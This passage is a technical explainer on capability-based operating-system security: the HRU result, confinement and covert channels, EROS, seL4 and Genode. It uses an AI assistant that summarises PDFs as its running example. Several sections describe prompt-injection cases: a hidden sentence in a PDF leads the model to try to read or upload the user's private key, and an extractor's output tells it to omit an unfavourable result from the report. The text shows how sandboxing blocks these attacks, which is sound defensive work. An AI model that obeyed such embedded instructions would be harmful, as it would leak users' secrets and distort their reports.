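Also in 1976, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman reached what seems to be the opposite conclusion in *Protection in Operating Systems*. They studied access matrices in general and let the designer of a system choose the rules for changing them. A rule might let a program add or delete other rights, or create rows and columns, if certain rights are in certain cells. They proved that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether a given right could ever reach a program that did not have it.

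Rothstein's lecture slides, *The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result* (2005), outline the proof, which uses a protection system to imitate a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that can run any algorithm. Cells of the matrix represent tape squares, the rights in them represent symbols, and each change to the matrix performs one step of the computation. The designer can arrange for a particular right to appear only if the machine stops. An algorithm that could always predict whether the right will appear could then predict whether any program will ever stop, which Alan Turing had shown to be impossible.

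The two results are compatible because they concern different questions. Harrison and colleagues looked for one method that would work for every possible set of rules, including sets chosen to build a computer out of access rights. Take-grant's four fixed rules are too weak to build one. The choice of rules is therefore a security decision, because it can determine whether anyone can analyse the system. Miller and Shapiro complain that people often misread the 1976 proof as showing that nobody can ever analyse a protection system, when it shows only that it is "depressingly easy" to design one that nobody can analyse.

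Harrison and colleagues also found restricted cases that an algorithm can decide, such as systems in which every command performs a single operation. Bishop puts take-grant in that class, but its place there is doubtful because its create rule adds both a node and an arrow. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the original paper, one in a proof about how hard the single-operation case is to decide.

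### The confinement problem

Suppose the text extractor comes from a company the user knows nothing about. It has to read the PDFs to do its job, but the user wants to be sure it does not send them to the company. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) gave this problem its name. Lampson pointed out that when a program does its job badly, the customer has the wrong output as evidence, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign.

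Some of the leaks Lampson listed are obvious. The program can write the data to a file its owner can read, send the owner a message, or keep the data until the owner next calls it. Others are less obvious. If the owner receives a copy of the bill, the program can encode a few bits in the amount. If the system stops two programs from opening the same file at once, the program can open and close a file in a pattern while a cooperating program keeps trying to open it, and each attempt reveals one bit. The program can also alternate between heavy and light work, so that another program can read the pattern from the speed of the machine. Lampson called this last kind of leak a covert channel, because nobody meant it to carry information.

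Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would be safe, but Lampson thought it quite impractical. He proposed that it could call programs the customer trusts, and that any other program it calls must also be confined. The customer would have to control what the program puts into the bill and the covert channels, which could mean slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity to hide the pattern. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that systems could close the ordinary channels with little loss of performance, but that closing the covert ones seemed to carry a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

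### Can capability systems confine a program?

For years, many researchers believed that capability systems could not close even the ordinary channels. Much of this belief goes back to a short 1984 paper by Earl Boebert. He considered a military rule under which a program with a high clearance may read files at a lower level but must not write to them, since it could then leak secrets. In his attack, a low-level program has a capability to write to a low-level file and stores that capability in the file. The high-level program may read the file, so it obtains the capability and can then copy secrets into the file. Li Gong summed up the supposed flaw in 1989: "the right to exercise access carries with it the right to grant access".

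Miller and colleagues reply that the attack works only if a program can send capabilities wherever it can send data. KeyKOS, EROS and nearly all other capability systems have separate rights for reading data and reading capabilities, so a high-level program that may read only data from the low-level file never receives the capability. The attack works on systems such as Amoeba, in which a capability is just a string of bits, and by the same reasoning it works on today's access tokens.

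The belief also rested on thinking of capabilities as copyable keys. In an object-capability system, a program can pass a capability only to a program it can already send messages to, so a program that starts with no connection to the outside cannot pass capabilities to programs outside. Paul Karger wrote of capability systems' "fundamental inability to solve the confinement problem", but eight pages later he described how KeyKOS solved it.

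The EROS constructor, which Shapiro explained in the mailing-list post *The EROS Constructor* (2005), is a trusted part of the operating system that starts new copies of one program. The developer gives it the program and the capabilities that each copy should start with, then seals it so that nobody can add more. The constructor is EROS's version of the KeyKOS factory. University of New South Wales lecture notes (2002) describe EROS as a redesign of KeyKOS.

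Before starting a copy, the customer can query the constructor to find out whether the copy would have any capability to the outside world beyond those the customer provides. The constructor can answer immediately, without examining the program's code, because it already has a record of the capabilities the developer installed. If the answer is no, the customer can safely provide memory, processor time and the PDFs. A developer could supply a fake constructor that always answers no, so the customer first checks that the constructor is genuine, using another trusted program that the system provides when it sets up the account.

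Some of the developer's capabilities are harmless, such as one for reading a shared code library. But an ordinary read-only capability to a folder is not safe enough, because the folder might contain a capability that allows writing. EROS therefore has "weak" capabilities. Any capability that a program fetches through a weak one becomes read-only and weak too. In a later reply on the same list, Shapiro (2005) added that a capability for sending messages to another program fails the test, because the system guarantees the behavior only of objects that the kernel implements, and the other program could do anything with a message.

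Jonathan Shapiro and Samuel Weber proved in 2000, for a mathematical model of EROS, that this mechanism confines programs. Miller and colleagues cite formal verification of a broader result, that any capability system with separate controls on data and on capabilities can enforce confinement. The EROS proof shows that capability systems can confine a program in principle, but it was done on paper and did not cover the kernel's code. seL4's authority confinement theorem addresses that gap for its own kernel.

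The method works only for programs the customer starts. Miller and Shapiro compare it to buying a pocket calculator, where the buyer can see that no wires come out of the box. A calculation service already running on someone else's website may have any number of connections. The folder-and-report assistant depends on such a service if its language model runs on a provider's servers. The launcher can confine the assistant on the laptop, but it cannot control text the assistant has sent to the model.

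### Confining authority and confining information

Shapiro wrote that "confinement of *data* is not absolutely possible" because of covert channels, while confinement of authority is possible. An accomplice can infer bits from changes in the machine's speed and use them to rebuild a sentence from a PDF. The accomplice can't rebuild a capability this way, because the kernel has no operation that turns bits into one. A confined extractor might therefore leak the contents of the PDFs very slowly, but it can't leak its right to read them.

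Shapiro also argued that covert channels let a program disclose information but do not let an outsider steal it, so a system can deal with viruses and hostile plugins without closing those channels. His correspondent, Brian Brunswick, doubted whether the distinction was useful, since a bug such as a buffer overflow might make a program disclose things too easily. Shapiro agreed that this was a concern. It is a greater concern for an AI component, because a hidden sentence in a PDF can prompt the disclosure without any bug in the code.

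Ordinary messages carry far more information than covert channels. In the four-node graph, the extractor can never get the right to read the private key, but if the assistant gets that right, it can read the key and write the contents to the extractor. Bishop describes a separate set of rules that add a dashed arrow wherever information could flow. For instance, if one program can write to a file and another can read it, the rules add an arrow from the first program to the second. Dashed arrows don't confer rights, so the take and grant rules cannot use them.

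*Conflux* (2026) makes the same distinction for its own theorem on authority confinement, noting that a system that passes every access check may still leak information through its outputs, its timing or the order of its actions. Ruling out such leaks requires noninterference, a stronger property under which changing the secret data changes nothing an outsider can observe.

Messages can also change what the receiver does with its own capabilities. The extractor has no capability to the report file, but if it returns an instruction to leave out an unfavourable result, and the assistant's model follows it, the extractor has changed the report. A theorem about the spread of capabilities would not rule this out, because no capability moved. The same can happen whenever one agent's output becomes part of another's prompt.

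A narrower channel reduces the risk. Miller and Shapiro describe a data diode, a small program that lets one component write whole numbers and another read them, and passes no capabilities in either direction. A component that only reports a PDF's page count could use one, and a page count leaves little room for instructions. The extractor could not use one, because it must return whatever text the PDF contains.

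## How seL4 enforces capabilities

A narrow channel such as the data diode protects the user only if no wider channel exists beside it. On seL4, every channel between programs depends on a capability. The kernel's message passing comes from L4, a family of small, fast kernels that dates from the mid-1990s. seL4's capabilities owe more to KeyKOS and EROS, which controlled how capabilities spread, and to the earlier CAP computer, in which capabilities controlled access to physical memory. The group that wrote seL4, now called Trustworthy Systems, also wrote an earlier L4 kernel that shipped on billions of modem chips.

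seL4 has no files, folders or user accounts. It provides about ten kinds of object, such as threads, address spaces and message endpoints, and other programs have to build everything else from them. According to Grosvenor and Walker (2026), in *seL4 Reference Manual*, the only basic system call that needs no capability is Yield, with which a program gives up the rest of its turn on the processor.

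### Capability spaces

The kernel stores capabilities in tables called CNodes, which resemble Dennis and Van Horn's C-lists. A CNode has a fixed number of slots, each of which is empty or holds one capability. That capability can refer to another CNode, so a set of capabilities can span several tables. Each thread has a root CNode, and the capabilities reachable from it make up the thread's capability space.

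A program refers to a capability by a number, its address in this space. In an example from Elkaduwe and colleagues, a thread tries to send a message through address `0xFA10`. The kernel finds the thread's root CNode and looks in slot FA, which leads to a second CNode. Slot 10 of that CNode holds a capability to an endpoint, the object that carries messages. The kernel checks that the capability allows sending, then performs the call.

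Programs have to build and maintain their capability tables themselves. Reusch, Hille and colleagues (2026) point out in their lecture slides, *seL4*, that this keeps list management out of the kernel, but each program must estimate how many slots it will need and remove empty tables.

### Memory

When seL4 starts, it keeps a fixed amount of memory for itself and gives the first program capabilities to the rest, called untyped memory. To create an object, a program uses one of these capabilities to "retype" some of the memory, for instance into a thread, a CNode, an endpoint or a frame (a block of memory that can hold ordinary data). The program gets full rights over the new object and can pass on some or all of them. It can also split off a smaller piece of untyped memory for another program to manage.

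The kernel never allocates memory for objects on its own, so a program cannot exhaust the kernel's memory by creating thousands of threads. It can create only what fits in the untyped memory it holds. If the launcher gives the assistant no untyped memory, the assistant cannot create any objects. According to Reusch and colleagues, this design makes programs more complicated and memory more fragmented.

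Retyping also protects the capability tables. A region of memory can hold only one kind of object at a time, and a program can read or write only the frames in its address space. Once memory becomes a CNode, no program can map it and write a forged capability into it. A program needs a capability to the CNode to ask the kernel to copy, move or delete the capabilities in it. If the launcher withholds that capability too, the assistant can use its capabilities but not rearrange them.

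### Messages, rights and badges

An endpoint carries short messages between threads. The sender waits until a receiver is ready, and then the kernel copies the message. A capability to an endpoint can include up to four rights. Write allows sending, and Read allows receiving. Grant allows the sender to attach capabilities to a message. The weaker GrantReply allows only a call, in which the sender waits for an answer.

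The Grant right determines whether authority can spread through an endpoint. If a program without the Grant right attaches a capability to a message, the kernel delivers the data but not the capability. This separation of data from capabilities defeats Boebert's attack.

A program that serves several clients also needs to know which one is calling. When the launcher derives a new endpoint capability, it can give that capability a number, called a badge, which the kernel delivers with every message sent through the capability. The client cannot change or remove the badge, so it cannot pose as another client. The kernel does not interpret the badge. A server might use it to identify a client, a document or a set of permitted requests.

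The client also cannot tell what is at the other end, so a designer can put a filtering program there, as Heiser notes.

Messages are too short to hold the text of a PDF, so programs usually exchange larger amounts of data through shared frames. Two programs can map the same frame with different rights. If the extractor has Read and Write and the assistant has only Read, the processor prevents the assistant from changing the text. The kernel only sets up the mapping, so later reads need no system call.

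### Processor time

An assistant confined to its own memory could still slow down everything else by running constantly. seL4's mixed-criticality system (MCS) configuration therefore uses capabilities to control processor time too. A thread can run only if it has a scheduling context, an object that limits how much processor time (the budget) the thread can use in each period. With a budget of 2 milliseconds and a period of 10 milliseconds, the assistant could use at most 20% of one processor core.

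Heiser's example is a vehicle in which a network driver has a higher priority than the control loop. The driver can interrupt the loop as soon as data arrives, but its budget of 3 microseconds in every 10 limits it to 30% of the processor. The control loop needs at most 60%, so it meets its deadlines even if the driver misbehaves.

A new scheduling context contains no time, and adding time requires a separate capability that the launcher can keep. The budget is only an upper limit. The kernel does not check whether the processor has enough time for all the budgets, so a low-priority thread may get less than its budget or nothing.

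A server can also run without its own scheduling context. When a client calls it, the kernel lends it the client's scheduling context, which returns to the client with the reply. The server's work therefore uses the client's CPU time budget, but the client has to trust the server to reply. A hostile client can leave the server stuck in the middle of a request by calling just before that budget runs out. The designer can give the server a timeout handler, which returns an error to that client and resets the server for the next one.

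### The assistant, a reader and a writer

Suppose the launcher splits the folder-and-report job among three components. The reader extracts text from the PDFs, the writer produces the report file, and the assistant contains the harness. Because seL4 has no files, the launcher copies the PDFs from a file system into frames, and at the end it saves the report from other frames. It also maps the frames into the components' address spaces, so the components need no capabilities to change those address spaces themselves.

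| Component | Slot | Object | Rights | Badge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 1 | Reader's endpoint | Write, GrantReply | 7 |
| Assistant | 2 | Writer's endpoint | Write, GrantReply | 7 |
| Assistant | 3 | Endpoint of the proxy to the model | Write, GrantReply | 7 |
| Assistant | mapped | Text frames | Read | none |
| Assistant | mapped | Draft frames | Read, Write | none |
| Reader | 1 | Reader's endpoint | Read | none |
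| Reader | 2 | Reply object | Reply, without Grant | none |
| Reader | mapped | PDF frames | Read | none |
| Reader | mapped | Text frames | Read, Write | none |
| Writer | 1 | Writer's endpoint | Read | none |
| Writer | 2 | Reply object | Reply, without Grant | none |
| Writer | mapped | Draft frames | Read | none |
| Writer | mapped | Report frames | Read, Write | none |

If an attacker uses a malformed PDF to take over the reader, they can supply false text but cannot reach the network or the report directly. They could still put instructions for the model in that text, so the table limits the reader's permissions more tightly than its authority. The writer can enforce rules such as a maximum length or plain text only. It should copy the draft before checking it, because otherwise a second thread in the assistant could change it after the check.

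### One tool call

Suppose the model's reply requests the text of the third PDF, and the reader is waiting for work with no scheduling context of its own. The call then goes as follows:

1. The harness puts a code for "extract text" and the number 3 into a message, and makes a call on slot 1.
2. The processor switches to privileged mode. The kernel finds the assistant's root CNode, looks in slot 1 and confirms that the endpoint capability includes Write.
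3. The kernel copies the message to the reader, along with badge 7. It records in the reader's reply object that the assistant is waiting, and lends the reader the assistant's scheduling context.
4. The reader checks that the client with badge 7 may ask for PDF 3. It extracts the text and writes it to the text frames.
5. The reader replies with the length of the text. The kernel wakes the assistant and returns its scheduling context. The right to reply works only once per call, so the reader cannot send a second answer.
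6. The harness reads the text from the shared frames and appends it to the prompt.

Splitting the job this way adds little time. Heiser puts a message and its reply at about 720 processor cycles on an x86 machine, or about a quarter of a microsecond at 3 gigahertz. A language model usually takes seconds to answer.

### Refused calls

Suppose a hidden sentence in a PDF gets the model to request the user's private key, and the harness sends the key's path to the reader component. The kernel delivers this message because it does not interpret the contents. The request fails because the reader has no frame containing the key and no capability to a file system.

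A hostile component might instead try every slot number. If it makes a call on slot 9, which is empty, the kernel stops the thread and sends a fault message to a handler that the launcher has chosen. The message contains the address the thread tried and the reason for the failure. The handler can record the attempt and restart the thread, or leave it stopped. If the thread has no handler, it never runs again.

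Only some refusals produce a fault message. If the assistant tries to receive on slot 1, perhaps to intercept requests meant for the reader, the missing Read right causes a fault. A call through an endpoint capability that lacks Write only returns an error to the caller, and a plain send through it fails silently, so a log of faults would miss both.

### Weakening and revoking a capability

The launcher created the reader's endpoint from untyped memory, so its original capability to the endpoint had every right and no badge. It makes the assistant's capability with the Mint operation, specifying a destination slot, the rights Write and GrantReply, and badge 7. If a program calls Mint with more rights than the original has, the kernel silently gives the new capability only the original's rights.

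The kernel records where each capability came from in a capability derivation tree. Here is part of the tree if the launcher keeps the badged capabilities and gives each assistant a copy:

```
untyped memory (launcher)
└─ reader's endpoint, all rights, no badge (launcher)
   ├─ Read (reader)
   ├─ Write, GrantReply, badge 7 (launcher)
   │  └─ copy (assistant)
   └─ Write, GrantReply, badge 8 (launcher)
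      └─ copy (second assistant)
```

To cut off the first assistant, the launcher applies Revoke to its own badge 7 capability. The kernel then deletes every capability below that one in the tree, whichever program's capability space it is in. The launcher keeps its own capability, so it can hand out a new copy later. Revoking from the unbadged capability would cut off both assistants and the reader.

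Revoking from the untyped memory destroys the endpoint itself and anything else the launcher made from that memory. Elkaduwe and colleagues point out that a manager can remove all of a subsystem's authority in one such operation if it built the subsystem from one piece of untyped memory. The kernel also clears the memory before anyone can use it for new objects, so the next job cannot find text from the PDFs there.

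This is more convenient than Redell's forwarder, because the launcher does not need an extra program in front of the reader. But the tree has few levels. If the assistant could give its copy to another program, the kernel would place the new capability beside the assistant's in the tree, not below it. The launcher could revoke both, but the assistant could not use Revoke to take back the new one. A chain of programs in which each can revoke from the next would still need forwarders.

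As with a forwarder, a call already under way can still finish, because the reader's right to reply no longer depends on the endpoint. The launcher can use a separate operation to cancel all messages with a given badge that are still waiting at the endpoint.

Deleting thousands of capabilities can take a long time, and seL4 keeps interrupts off while the kernel runs. It therefore deletes them in small steps and pauses if an interrupt is waiting. Some copies may still work during a pause, so the launcher should treat the access as gone only when Revoke has finished. The launcher must also keep its own thread and capabilities out of the memory it is revoking. Otherwise it may delete itself partway through and leave the revocation incomplete.

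### Fixed systems

Even a simple system contains hundreds or thousands of seL4 objects, and Heiser compares programming directly on the kernel to writing in assembly language. His group recommends the Microkit, a framework in which the designer decides on all components and connections in advance. Its basic unit is the protection domain, a program in its own address space. According to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 Microkit*, each protection domain also has a capability space, a thread, a scheduling context and an object for receiving signals. A Trustworthy Systems tutorial notes that a new protection domain cannot do much except run its own code.

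The designer lists the protection domains, shared memory and channels in one file. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Microkit User Manual (v2.3.0)*, a tool turns this description into an image that a particular board can load. The part of the file for the assistant and the reader might look like this:

```xml
<protection_domain name="assistant" priority="10">
  <program_image path="assistant.elf" />
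  <map mr="text" vaddr="0x4000000" perms="r" />
</protection_domain>
<protection_domain name="reader" priority="20">
  <program_image path="reader.elf" />
  <map mr="pdfs" vaddr="0x4000000" perms="r" />
  <map mr="text" vaddr="0x5000000" perms="rw" />
</protection_domain>
<channel>
  <end pd="assistant" id="1" pp="true" />
  <end pd="reader" id="1" />
</channel>
```

The last four lines let the assistant call the reader. The reader has the higher priority because the Microkit lets a component call only components with higher priority than its own. This rule prevents two components from waiting for each other forever.

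The Microkit translates this file into capDL, a language for listing every kernel object and every capability to it. It then uses the capDL description to generate a start-up program that creates the objects and distributes the capabilities. The aim is to allow only the interactions that the designer's file permits, but in January 2025 Heiser described the proofs of this translation as incomplete.

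A reviewer can therefore see, before the assistant runs, what it can reach. If the full file has no channel or shared memory between the reader and the network proxy, the reader has no direct way to send a PDF out. The reviewer still has to check indirect routes, such as the one through the assistant.

The drawback is that the user cannot add a tool or start a second assistant unless the designer allowed for it. The designer must also choose the size of the PDF region in advance, so a large folder might not fit. This approach suits a car or an aircraft, whose software rarely changes between updates, better than an assistant whose next task is unknown.

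### Dynamic systems

In a dynamic system, the launcher can keep running and hold untyped memory, which it uses to build new components for each job. It destroys them later. The launcher then remains part of the trusted computing base for as long as the machine is on. If a bug makes it put the wrong capability in the assistant's slot 3, the kernel will allow the assistant whatever access that capability grants.

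Passing untyped memory to less trusted components also carries risks. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a flaw in earlier versions for 32-bit Arm processors that let a program crash the kernel. To trigger it, a program needed capabilities to map and unmap memory in a certain order. Components in systems built with Microkit or its predecessor CAmkES did not have these capabilities, but any component with untyped memory could create a thread that did. The flaw was in code that the proofs assume is correct, so it affected verified configurations too.

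Much of the group's recent work builds on LionsOS, which adds services such as networking and storage to the Microkit. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues, 2025) describes LionsOS as an operating system for embedded devices, with a static design and small, separate modules. It reports excellent performance on work that makes many system calls. Large systems are still awkward to describe by hand, and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) includes a talk on Acacia, a tool that generates the Microkit files from larger building blocks.

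The same programme includes a talk on running Windows and desktop Linux in virtual machines on LionsOS. This matters for AI components because their harnesses and tools are usually written for an ordinary operating system. A designer could put a whole Linux system in one component and give it only the channels in the table. Programs inside it would rely on Linux's weaker protection, but an attacker who took over Linux would still have only the component's capabilities.

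Carrels, a project that began in April 2025 with US Air Force funding, tries to make LionsOS more flexible. Trustworthy Systems' *Carrels* describes a system that starts with a fixed number of empty "proto-containers". The system loads each program into one of these, which becomes empty again when the program ends. Each program file includes a list of signed capabilities for the outside services it may use, such as networking and storage. Two copies of the same program can have different rights, for example to use a cloud service under different identities.

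Zhu (2026) presented Carrels at the seL4 summit on 3 September as a way to extend a largely static system into a "semi-dynamic platform". Preliminary results showed low overhead. The project aims to start, stop and run programs at least as fast as Linux containers do. *MettEagle* (2025) provides some evidence that this is achievable. It built containers on L4Re, another system in the L4 family, and found performance comparable to that of Linux containers, with faster start-up in some cases.

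With Carrels, a user could start a fresh assistant for each folder, give it rights for that job only, and remove it afterwards. The number of proto-containers would limit how many assistants could run at once, so on a machine with eight, a ninth job would have to wait. The code that loads programs and checks their signed capabilities would also have to be correct, because it decides which services each assistant can use.

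## How Genode builds a whole system from delegated resources

Carrels adds some flexibility to a mostly fixed seL4 system, whereas Genode lets any component with memory to spare create other components and destroy them later. Genode supplies the parts of an operating system that a microkernel leaves out, and runs each driver, file system, network stack and graphics server as a separate component. *Genode Foundations* (Feske, 2026) describes a toolkit with hundreds of ready-made components, for anything from devices with 4 megabytes of memory to general-purpose computers. Sculpt OS is a general-purpose operating system built with Genode.

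The components form a tree. Each component except the root has a parent, which creates it, gives it memory from the parent's own allocation and decides which services it can use. In the folder-and-report job, the assistant would be one component, and its parent's configuration would determine what it can reach.

### Objects and the capabilities to them

A Genode component offers its functions to other components through remote procedure call (RPC) objects. When a file server creates such an object, the kernel records an identity for it and puts a reference in the server's capability space. Calls then work much as they do on seL4, with each component using its own number for the object.

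A component passes on a capability by including it in a call or a reply. The kernel finds the object in the sender's capability space and adds a reference to it in the receiver's space, unless the receiver already has one. If the sender gives the number of an empty slot, the receiver gets an invalid capability.

Genode's model has no separate rights like seL4's Read, Write and Grant. Any component that holds a capability can call the object's functions and pass the capability on. To give the assistant weaker access, the file server has to create another object that does less, such as one that rejects writes. Because Genode has no equivalent of Grant, a reviewer should assume that two cooperating components can exchange capabilities whenever one can call the other.

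### A parent and its child

A new component starts as an empty protection domain. Its parent loads the code, starts a thread and installs a single capability, which lets the child call the parent. The child has no other information about the system, not even its own name, and must request everything it needs from its parent.

The root of the tree is a component named core, which controls the memory, processors and devices. Core starts one child, init, and gives it all the available resources. Init reads a configuration and starts the components listed in it. One of these can be another init, with its own configuration and children.

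A child must trust its parent completely, because the parent supplied its code and memory and can destroy it at any time. The parent does not have to trust the child, so a component can run risky code in a child. Feske's examples include PDF engines, which are too complex to be free of security flaws. The assistant could start the text extractor as its child, give it one PDF as read-only data and refuse all its other requests.

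Feske describes a video player built this way. It runs an unmodified playback program as a child that receives the media file, a virtual screen and an audio output. If a malformed video takes over that program, the program can produce wrong pictures or sound, but it cannot open the user's other files or use the network.

The parent's power is a problem when the parent is an AI component. Suppose the assistant starts a helper that asks the user for a password. A hostile assistant could read the password from the helper's memory. Feske suggests that complex programs should ask a small, trusted loader component to start other programs for them. The assistant could still stop the helper but not interfere with it while it runs. But the assistant would also supply the helper's code, so the user would still need a way to check that the helper is genuine.

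### How a request reaches a server

A connection to a service is called a session. The assistant gets a session for reading the PDFs as follows:

1. The file server tells init that it offers a service named `File_system`, and gives init a capability for creating and closing sessions.
2. The assistant asks init for a `File_system` session with the label `pdfs -> /`.
3. Init checks its configuration. It can refuse the request, provide the service itself, send the request to another of its children or pass it up to its own parent.
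4. In this case it chooses the file server. It adds `assistant ->` to the front of the label and asks the server to create the session.
5. The file server finds the policy for the full label, which limits the session to one folder. It creates a session object and returns a capability to it, which init passes to the assistant.

The assistant can choose the end of the label but not the prefix that init adds, so it cannot pose as another component. The prefix serves much the same purpose as a badge in seL4.

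After the session opens, the assistant calls the file server directly, so init doesn't slow down individual reads but can't check them either. As on seL4, a designer who wants such checks can put a filtering component between the assistant and the file server.

### The job as a Genode configuration

Genode used XML for its configurations for almost two decades. Version 26.02 replaced it with Genode's own format, human-inclined data (HID), and kept XML support only for a transition period, according to the release notes (Genode, 2026). Genode's *Sculpt OS release 26.10* (2026), dated 30 October, drops XML entirely, so configurations from older guides need to be converted to HID before use.

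The rules are in Genode's *Human-inclined data (HID) syntax*. A `+` starts an entry, indentation shows which entry it belongs to, and `|` joins several short lines into one. A line that starts with `.` is a comment, and a single `-` ends the file. The part of init's configuration for the folder-and-report job might look like this:

```
config
+ parent-provides
  + service ROM
  + service PD
  + service CPU
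  + service LOG
.
. drivers, network and model_proxy left out
.
+ start files | ram: 32M | caps: 300
  + provides | + service File_system
  + config
    . storage settings left out
    + policy | label: assistant -> pdfs -> /   | root: /papers  | writeable: no
    + policy | label: assistant -> report -> / | root: /summary | writeable: yes
  + route
    + any-service | + parent

+ start assistant | ram: 256M | caps: 400
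  + route
    + service File_system | label: pdfs -> /   | + child files
    + service File_system | label: report -> / | + child files
    + service Terminal                         | + child model_proxy
    + service ROM                              | + parent
    + service PD                               | + parent
    + service CPU                              | + parent
    + service LOG                              | + parent
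-
```

The assistant may request only the services listed in its routes. It has no route for `Nic`, the service that gives direct access to a network, so it cannot send network packets. Its `Terminal` session carries text to and from a proxy, which connects only to the language model. The last four routes provide boot files, memory, processor time and a log.

A file-system session gives access to a folder, not a single file, so the report needs its own folder. The assistant can also create other files in that folder.

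Two of the routes give the assistant more access than they appear to. The `ROM` route lets it read any boot file whose name it can guess, so a careful designer would list the permitted names. The `LOG` route lets it write text that anyone with access to the log can read.

Small configuration mistakes can also give a component far more access than the designer intended. Genode's sample configurations often include a default route that allows any service from the parent or any other component. Init applies this default to every component that has no `route` entry, so a designer who forgets the assistant's entry might give it network access. The example has no default route, so the same mistake would leave the assistant without services and unable to start.

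Genode also ignores malformed lines when it reads a configuration at run time. If an ignored line was a strict route and a general one follows it, the general route applies instead. Genode's `hid` tool can catch malformed lines beforehand and compare the file with a schema of permitted entries, but it can't check whether `/papers` is the right folder.

### Memory budgets

Feske compares Genode's memory accounts to bank accounts. Init starts with nearly all the machine's memory in its account. When it starts the assistant, it opens a new account and transfers 256 megabytes to it. The assistant can use this memory itself or give some of it to its own children. The setting `caps: 400` limits the number of capabilities in the same way, because a kernel can hold only a limited number. According to Feske, setting up a component takes about 35 capabilities, and 100 are enough for a typical one.

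A component can transfer memory only between an account and that account's reference account, which normally belongs to the parent. Without this rule, a child could steal memory from its parent. For example, if the assistant gave a helper 50 megabytes, the helper could pass the capability for its account to a cooperating server elsewhere in the tree. The server could then move the memory to its own account, and the assistant would not get it back by destroying the helper.

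Servers need memory to serve their clients. On an ordinary system, a program can keep opening windows without limit, and the graphics server uses more and more memory to keep track of them. When memory runs out, the kernel may kill the graphics server because it counts that memory as the server's rather than the program's.

On Genode, a client supplies the memory a server needs to serve it. When the assistant requests a session, it offers part of its own memory budget, and init transfers that amount to the server. If the assistant offers 1 megabyte for each of its two file-system sessions, it has at most 254 megabytes left for everything else. The server can refuse a session if the offer is too small, or ask for more later. When the session closes, the server has to return the memory, so it should keep each client's data in separate blocks. If it fails to return the memory, the parent can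 destroy the server or make up the missing amount from its own budget.

These budgets don't cover everything the assistant can use up. The kernel's scheduler divides processor time, and the configuration can only influence this by giving the assistant a low priority or restricting it to certain processor cores. The file server controls disk space, so unless `files` has a limit of its own, the assistant could fill the disk by writing an enormous report.

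### When the assistant asks for more

Suppose the model follows the hidden sentence in the stranger's PDF and tries to upload the user's private key. If the harness requests a `Nic` session, init finds no matching route and refuses. Init also refuses a request for a file-system session with the label `keys -> /`. If the harness requests the key's path through the session it already has, the server looks for that path inside `/papers` and finds nothing. An attempt to overwrite one of the PDFs fails because the session is read-only.

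These results still hold if the assistant has a tool that runs shell commands. Genode has a Unix-like environment in which the bash shell can start other programs. Bash is then their parent and supplies their memory from its own budget. If the assistant runs bash as its child, every program a command starts is below the assistant in the tree and can get only what the assistant can get.

The assistant might also run out of memory, perhaps because a PDF is very large. It can then request more from init, for example 64 megabytes. Init can include the request in a status report, and a separate manager component can read the report and change the configuration. The manager might raise the budget, restart the assistant or do nothing. If it does nothing, the assistant may stay stuck, but no other component loses memory. The limit would be pointless if the manager granted every request.

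If the designer mistakenly sets `ram` to `256G` instead of `256M` on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, init gives the assistant almost all the remaining memory without reporting an error.

### Taking access back

Once the report is written, the assistant or init can close the file-system sessions. Init sends the file server a close request, and the server destroys the session object. The kernel then removes every capability to that object, including any the assistant passed to other components. seL4 can delete one branch of copies and leave others in place, but destroying a Genode object cuts off every component that uses it. Servers therefore create a separate object for each session.

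This works only if the file server complies with the request. If it doesn't, init can destroy the whole server, which also cuts off its other clients. For a server that is too complex to trust, Feske suggests putting a small component between it and its clients. That component can end the session even if the server does not comply, much like Redell's forwarder.

Init can also destroy the assistant. All the memory that the assistant allocated from its account then disappears, even from components that shared it, and the budget returns to init. A server should therefore supply the memory it shares with a client, because a client that supplied it could take it away and crash the server during a request.

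The user can shut down the assistant by changing `+ start assistant` to `x start assistant`, which disables the entry. Init can also check at regular intervals whether a component still responds, and restart it if it doesn't. This helps with crashes, but a hostile component can keep responding normally while it does something else.

Sculpt OS lets the user make such changes while the system is running, and since version 26.04 its live configuration has applied edits to the connections between components immediately. Version 26.08 of the Genode framework also lets users rearrange a virtual file system while programs are using it (Genode, 2026), so a user could add a second folder of PDFs halfway through the job. But anyone who can edit the live configuration controls the system. The assistant must never get write access to it, because it could then add its own route to the network.

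### Counting the trusted computing base

On Genode, unlike on Linux, the trusted computing base differs from one component to another. It includes the kernel, the component's ancestors up to core, the services the component uses, and whatever those services depend on. Unrelated branches of the component tree are not part of it.

A reviewer can make the same count for each limit on the assistant:

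| Limit | Code that must be correct |
|---|---|
| It can read only the PDFs in `/papers` | Kernel, core, init, `files`, disk driver |
| It can connect only to the model | Kernel, core, init, `model_proxy` |
| It can use at most 256 megabytes | Kernel, core, init |

The disk driver is in the first row because a faulty driver could return part of the private key when `files` requests part of a PDF. The network driver can be left out of the second row if the proxy encrypts its traffic and checks that it has reached the right service. A faulty network driver could then lose the data or send it to the wrong recipient, but that recipient could not read it. The graphics server and the sound software are not in the table.

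Drivers can add to this count. Many devices can read and write memory without going through the processor's memory protection, so a malicious driver could use such a device to change any component or the kernel. Each driver for such a device therefore belongs in every row unless the machine has an IOMMU, which is hardware that restricts the device's memory access, and the system uses it correctly.

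The configuration also has to be correct. According to Genode's website, the complexity of both code and policy is the most fundamental security problem of modern general-purpose systems. The example is short enough to check by eye, but a complete desktop has many more routes to check.

### Genode's kernels and seL4's proofs

Genode runs on its own microkernel, on seL4, on several other L4 kernels and on Linux. Feske warns that not all of these kernels can implement Genode's capabilities securely. On Linux, which Genode's developers use mainly for quick tests, each component is an ordinary Linux process. The same configuration file can therefore give much weaker protection on some kernels than on others.

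Feske calls Genode's support for seL4 experimental. Genode moved it to seL4 version 13.0 in August 2025 (Genode, 2025), and seL4 reached version 16.0.0 in 2026. Even if the seL4 kernel were fully verified, the theorems would not cover core, init, `files` or any other Genode component. seL4 would enforce whatever access a faulty init granted, just as it would with a faulty launcher.

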